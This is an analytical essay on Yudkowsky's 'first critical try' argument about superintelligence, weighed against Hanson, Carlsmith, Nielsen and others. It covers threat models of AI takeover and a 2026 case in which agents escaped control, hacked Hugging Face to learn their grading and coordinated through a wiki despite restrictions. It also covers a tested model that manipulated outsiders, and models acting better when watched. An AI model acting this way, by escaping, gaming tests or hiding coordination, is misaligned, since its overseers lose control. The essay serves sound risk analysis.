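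So he presents building a superintelligence as one more case of a general rule. But he doesn't argue there that it falls under the rule, and says only that he realised it years ago. His reasons, such as the speed of a machine mind and the small number of safe designs, are in other essays.

### Six premises

Yudkowsky didn't set the argument out in steps. It needs at least six premises, of which three are general:

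1. Nature is neutral. No law of physics prevents an outcome because it would be terrible.
2. Some losses are final. After them, nobody is left who could try again.
3. Difficulty is unscaled. Nothing matches a problem to the abilities of the people who face it.

The other three are about AI:

4. The first misaligned superintelligence could defeat everyone.
5. It would do so before anyone corrected it.
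6. Safe trials on weaker systems do not reveal the failure beforehand.

The general premises support only the conclusion that there may be no second chance, because they don't specify which losses are final, only that some are. Somebody could accept all three and still expect a failure with the first superintelligence to be no more final than the failures of the first steam boilers. The universe was just as neutral then, and many boilers exploded and killed people, but engineers went on to build better ones.

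Yudkowsky needs the premises about AI to get from "there may be no second chance" to "there is only one try". If a misaligned superintelligence couldn't defeat everyone, the survivors could try again. If it moved slowly, people might notice and switch it off. If safe trials revealed the failure, there would still be only one first launch, but the builders would already have made their worst mistakes on machines that couldn't kill them.

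A rough calculation shows how much depends on these premises. Let *m* be the chance that the first superintelligence is misaligned when it starts to act, *d* the chance that a misaligned one could defeat everyone, and *u* the chance that it would then do so before anyone corrected it. The chance of a final failure is

*m* × *d* × *u*.

With values of 50%, 90% and 90%, this comes to about 40%. With 20%, 30% and 30%, it is less than 2%. Safe trials let builders lower *m* by finding and fixing failures in advance. Both sets of numbers are compatible with a neutral universe. Hanson pointed out this gap between what is possible and what is likely in a comment under the essay.

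### Would one project get that far ahead?

Hanson's posts of November 2008 bear on whether a single AI could defeat everyone, and how quickly. In the first one that he and Yudkowsky later reprinted, he asks readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools improve one another so well that it keeps them to itself until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He then asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. People have always used tools to make better tools, but Hanson counts at most three bursts of mutual improvement in history that substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

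Engelbart's team was his real-life test. He doubted that it would have done much better even if its members had time-travelled to see modern software, because most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones. These insights usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users. If AI develops in the same way, no project will get far ahead of the rest, and growth will be spread out and gradual enough for others to respond.

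Hanson also wrote that the gap between the winner and the other competitors grows when past wins make future wins easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. He wrote that it shrinks when competitors can copy one another or need one another's products.

Yudkowsky agreed that all these factors help determine how much people need to worry about Friendliness, and how soon, but he added one he called recursivity, meaning how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. A better computer mouse helps its inventors only a little with their next invention, whereas an AI that is good at designing AIs might design a better AI. He thought recursivity and the advantage of past wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. He also suggested that one AI could seize all the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against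 other AIs.

Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and couldn't see why past wins should help AIs more than they help human teams. The exchange left both premises open. Neither man thought that nature would step in. Hanson even noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, so he knew that one competitor can take everything. The premises they disagreed about concern how AI research works, and a thought experiment about a universe without God could not have settled them.

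### When a try becomes critical

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, asks whether the idea applies only to AI and finds that much of it applies to nearly everything. Somebody who sips from a new bottle of water gets one try to find out whether it contains a deadly poison, and won't learn from a failure. People don't worry about this because the poison is so unlikely. By definition, nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe either, but that is alarming only if the catastrophe is reasonably likely.

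People also get some complicated things right on the first try, such as the moon landing, by practising in less dangerous conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith thinks a core part of the worry is that nobody can practise like this with AI. He points out that this premise about safe trials is separate from the idea of a single try.

He then says when a try would be critical. An AI has a *decisive strategic advantage* if it could kill or disempower all humans by trying to. From then on, people's survival depends on what the AI chooses to do, since they can no longer rely on its being too weak. Carlsmith accepts that if this moment comes, there will be a first critical try. People may not know when it is happening, and an even more powerful AI might confront them with another one later. But he doesn't think it has to come in the form that Yudkowsky's essays suggest, and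 he distinguishes four forms:

- *Unilateral.* One AI could take over without help from any other. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system, and that they should try.
- *Coordination.* A group of AIs could take over by working together. This is harder to avoid, because people may need some powerful AIs to guard against others, and the guards might join in.
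- *Short-term correlation.* Many AIs seeking power at about the same time could overwhelm people without any agreement among themselves. A war might prompt them all, or the sight of one AI rebelling. Cutting off communication between them wouldn't prevent it.
- *Long-term correlation.* The same thing happens over a longer period. This is easier to avoid, since people who have six months between one escape and the next have time to deal with each.

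Given Carlsmith's distinctions, Hanson's view is only partly reassuring. If growth is spread across many projects, no single AI may ever be able to defeat everyone, so the premise about the first misaligned superintelligence could be false. But the AIs might still be able to defeat everyone together. In that case the critical moment might be hard to recognise, because it would come when people had handed over enough of their economy and defences, with no single launch to mark it.

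Carlsmith says that the danger of each kind of critical try depends mainly on how hard it is to give an AI safe motives, but he leaves that question aside. His essay is therefore more useful for understanding what the first-try claim means than for judging whether it is cause for alarm.

### How far to distrust the universe

In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, also from 2024, Carlsmith compares the attitude behind Yudkowsky's argument to Werner Herzog's in the film *Grizzly Man*. Timothy Treadwell lived among wild bears and treated them gently until one of them ate him, and Herzog accuses him of not taking nature's indifference seriously. Carlsmith calls this attitude *deep atheism*, meaning a fundamental mistrust of nature and of "bare intelligence". He too takes seriously the warning that being gentle to something does not protect people from it.

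But a neutral universe is only a reason to mistrust nature, not intelligence. Parents care about their children, even though they are made of the same particles as the rest of nature. Whether a particular clever machine would care about people depends on how people had made it. Going from "nature doesn't care about us" to "an AI wouldn't care about us" adds a claim about minds, which needs its own evidence.

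Carlsmith has doubts about what this mistrust leads people to want. Hanson had complained that people who worry about AI treat it as alien and seek too much control over the values that will shape the future. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith finds parts of the complaint implausible but thinks Hanson has noticed something real. If a slight difference in values is enough to ruin the future once a powerful mind acts on it, then other people's values aren't safe either, because humans also differ in their values. A consistent deep atheist might trust nobody else with the future. Carlsmith returns to the problems with always wanting control in the last essay of the series.

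This is a good objection to an extreme form of the view. People with very different values have long lived alongside one another without checking that everyone else's values were exactly right. Carlsmith observes in his essay on critical tries that no human today could take over the world without the cooperation of other humans. He suggests asking how much of our comfort about powerful groups of people depends on their good values and how much on other things, and whether those other things would still work with AIs. If they would, the AIs' alignment wouldn't need to be perfect.

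In *Notes on deep atheism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) describes, alongside deep atheism, an attitude he calls "optimistic cosmism", which gives weight to the surprising good things about the universe. But a cosmist and a deep atheist could agree completely about the chance that a given AI would escape its makers. Their attitudes probably matter most when there is little evidence, since each will make different assumptions about what is unknown.

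### From neural networks to space probes

Yudkowsky's wording in 2022 was much more specific to AI. In *AGI Ruin*, he explained the trouble with a first critical try using an example from neural networks. For decades, researchers built them with a complicated function called a sigmoid, which works badly when a network has many layers. Then they found that a far simpler function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, works much better. Yudkowsky expected people to face the first critical try with the equivalent of sigmoids, because nobody would have had time to find the simple methods that work. He didn't claim that any of the difficulties would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

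In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares returned to general examples, comparing the problem to launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and keeping computers secure. They see the central difficulty as the gap between the time before an AI can kill everyone, when people can test their methods, and the time after, when those methods have to work. Yudkowsky developed the comparison with three main examples in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026).

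NASA's engineers designed the Viking 1 lander to receive new software by radio after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and the engineers never regained contact.

NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it should have entered orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had most likely leaked past a valve during eleven months of flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test the probe in a vacuum chamber on the ground, but they couldn't reproduce eleven months of weightlessness.

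The French built the Maginot Line using what they had learnt in the First World War. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest faster than the French had thought possible, and France fell before it could apply the new lesson.

These examples support the AI premises better than they support the general premises. Viking shows how a failure can destroy the means of correcting it, the Mars Observer shows how a problem can escape careful tests, and the Maginot Line shows how an enemy can win before the defenders adjust. So each AI premise describes something that has already happened to competent people.

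But no example combines all three on a scale that leaves nobody to recover. NASA flew copies of several of the Mars Observer's instruments on a later probe, Mars Global Surveyor, which worked. Yudkowsky himself notes that the mission was a single try for the managers and scientists who had staked their careers on it, but not for humanity. France got another chance in 1944 because it had allies Germany had not defeated. The argument depends heavily on the word "everyone" in the fourth premise, and the analogies can't support it.

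Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, opens with another similar case, the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test. The American designers expected the bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. The unexpected fallout killed people and seriously exposed more than a thousand to radiation. The consequences were terrible, but the blast was limited, and the designers survived to correct their calculations.

Two of the historical cases also suggest that the sixth premise is stronger than Yudkowsky needs, because builders can be unready simply by not acting on what trials reveal. French war games had shown that Germany might get through the Ardennes, but the high command disregarded them, and Germany did. According to a commenter, at least two people had worked out how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. The authorities thought the technical fix too expensive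 and put a prohibition in the manuals instead, but the control room didn't display the number operators needed to obey it.

Yudkowsky compares testing an AI to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they would steal a billion. The test fails because an intelligent thief can tell when stealing is worthwhile. A space probe, by contrast, can't detect whether it is in a test chamber. A commenter, Daniel, called this a huge difference between AI and nearly every other field of engineering. This difference gives the premise about safe trials its strongest support, and it is peculiar to AI.

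### Does "one try" mean more than "extinction"?

A commenter called Matthew asked Yudkowsky's supporters whether there was any extinction risk that people had *more* than one shot at. His examples of extinction risks were an approaching asteroid, runaway global warming, and genetically engineered geniuses who turned out to be psychopaths. He argued that if "one-shot" means only that nobody can undo an extinction, it adds nothing to the word "extinction".

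The best answer was that a try is critical when the attempt itself is likely to prevent further attempts. If a mission to deflect an asteroid fails, people can send another while there is time, so their limit is a deadline. But launching a misaligned superintelligence might stop them from launching anything afterwards. This definition makes the term useful, but it depends on what a superintelligence could do to its makers, so "one try" in this sense already includes the premises about AI.

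Another commenter observed that an attempt is more of a first try the less it resembles all the earlier ones put together. That turns the sixth premise into a question of how much the attempt differs from them, and most of the serious replies to Yudkowsky address that question.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky conflated the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments. Yudkowsky's defenders replied in the comments on *Irretrievability* that he had never denied people could learn *something*, and that the question was whether they would learn enough. They are right about his argument, but as several readers noted, he gives no way to estimate how much is enough. He thinks it obvious that moving from today's AIs to a superintelligence will change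 conditions far more than moving a probe from a laboratory into space. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of what people learn along the way will still hold.

Sam Marks, whose older comment had become part of the argument, restated his view that each new level of AI capability brings some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, so there will be critical tries. He also thinks people can reduce that probability substantially by preparing with weaker AIs. How much they can reduce it depends on how long they have the weaker AIs, how well they use the time, and how similar those AIs are to the stronger ones.

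Daniel, who largely agrees with Yudkowsky, expects several critical tries during rapid improvement, as each generation of AIs helps build the next. If there were two independent tries, each with a one-in-three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%. If preparation of the kind Marks describes halved the risk of each try, that chance would fall to 1 − (5/6)², or about 31%. Both men can accept this arithmetic, but they differ over how much preparation would help and how many tries there will be.

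Daniel puts the chance of failure on the present course at 80 or 90%. He blames much of that on competition between companies, their secrecy and bias towards optimism, and how little anyone understands about how AIs work, rather than on nature or the machines. The six premises leave these causes out, although people have more power over them than over anything the premises include.

Having a single try doesn't imply failure. One reader pointed out that every war is a single try for both sides, and that Germany's plan for invading France, which worked, was as much of a gamble as the Maginot Line. Someone else asked whether an AI's first attempt at a takeover would also be a single try for the AI. The reply was that a side in a war needs only to make fewer mistakes than its opponent, and that defeating one AI probably wouldn't stop later ones from trying. If that is right, people would have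 to defeat every AI that tried.

Another commenter thought the answer depended on what kind of misaligned AI people were likely to get. An AI that secretly schemes to take power may leave no second chance, while one that merely cheats on its tasks or pursues a muddled goal incompetently would be a nuisance that people could survive and study. The general premises give no way to tell these two kinds of AI apart.

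### Making failures survivable

The second premise, that some losses are final, is not purely a fact about nature. Nielsen (2024) shows this in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, where he worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and easy methods by which a small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on what defences people have and on the order in which they invent things, though some people think the existence of such recipes is just a property of the universe. A germ that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that has immunity, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if people build an effective shield first.

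Nielsen allows for exceptions. If somebody found an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, no defence would help, and people could only avoid the research that led there. This possibility doesn't worry him much. So a superintelligence might be like the germ or like the black hole. Nielsen also warns that an obedient superintelligence would be dangerous in the hands of a doomsday cult, so even a perfectly successful first try at alignment wouldn't remove all the danger.

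Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for building such defences in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff and called superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. They recommended *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They warned that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

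Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They see alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences, and resilience as the most neglected part. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is a strong reason not to rely on alignment alone. If many people can obtain such a model, some will use one that nobody has aligned, however careful the leading companies are.

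The most useful reply to the first-try claim is to try to make the fourth and fifth premises false, because this doesn't require the builders to get everything right. Well-defended computers, quick detection of new diseases and institutions that can keep working through a crisis would make it harder for a misaligned AI to defeat everyone before anyone corrected it.

Its weak point is that the bottlenecks Kapoor and colleagues describe mostly slow the use of AI by people who follow the rules. A hospital can't adopt a new drug until the trials are finished, but an AI breaking into computers wouldn't wait for anyone's approval. They also report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced when given open-ended work. This is evidence that AI can't yet run its own research, though they plan to repeat the test with better models because the result may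 change.

Yudkowsky's general reply to all such plans is that the whole set of defences gets only one try. If people rely on several superintelligences to keep one another in check, for example, and the scheme fails, everyone is dead and nobody can try another. He is right, but as one commenter pointed out, his own preferred policy, a worldwide ban on advanced AI, would get only one try too. Everything humanity does about a possible extinction counts as one try in this sense, so the reply can't help anyone choose between a ban, better defences and better alignment. To choose, people need to know which is most likely to work.

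### The escapes of 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly got out of their makers' control, and people survived to investigate. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them on a test. Other agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) date the first escapes to May and the attacks on other companies to July in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. OpenAI gave its first public account at the end of July, and in August outside investigators revealed that the incidents had been much worse than it had implied.

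People found these failures and stopped the agents, though new groups of agents started up again over the summer. Both sides had expected failures in weaker systems to be survivable. Yudkowsky had written in *AGI Ruin* that people could gather all sorts of information from AIs too weak to kill them, and Carlsmith had written that people might catch AIs attempting to take over and learn from it. An outcome that two theories predict equally well doesn't favour either, so nobody can refute the first-try claim by pointing out that we are still here or confirm it by pointing to the escapes.

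Some of OpenAI's agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions. This counts against one of Carlsmith's hopes, that groups of AIs might be unable to coordinate because they lacked a private channel. More than two months also passed between the first escapes and OpenAI's public account, which is relevant to the fifth premise, about how such delays compare with the speed of an AI.

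There is also recent evidence on whether safe trials can reveal a failure. In July an Anthropic model that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing tried to manipulate people outside the test. The institute later investigated the case and found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may behave better when they suspect that somebody is watching, like the borrower with ten dollars. It is hard to distinguish these explanations using a test that the models recognise.

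### What the general wording is good for

In a passage that Nielsen quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through". Yudkowsky's general argument removes this kind of comfort. Every species survives all its tests until the one that kills it, and no law of nature gives people an ability to come through. Even careful thinkers need reminding of this, since von Neumann was one of the cleverest people of his century and had helped to build the atomic bomb.

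Presenting the single try as an ordinary kind of problem also helps. Readers who would dismiss a story about a rogue AI can understand a lander that loses its antenna and see that the engineers weren't fools.

The general wording of the first-try claim makes it easy to mistake a doubt about AI for a doubt about reality. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky writes as though his opponents can't bear to understand that some mistakes are final, and he calls people who argue that way "disaster monkeys". Some people surely do refuse to understand this, but Carlsmith and Marks understand it and have doubts about AI instead. Carlsmith doubts that any one AI has to be able to defeat everyone, and Marks thinks that work on weaker systems can teach people a good deal about stronger ones. The Maginot Line example doesn't address either doubt.

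One commenter cited Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, for the view that nothing is truly unique, so people can usually learn at least something from similar cases. The commenter asked whether safety researchers at the leading companies find that lessons from one model carry over to the next. Those researchers could answer that now for their current models and keep checking whether the answer changes as the models get more powerful.
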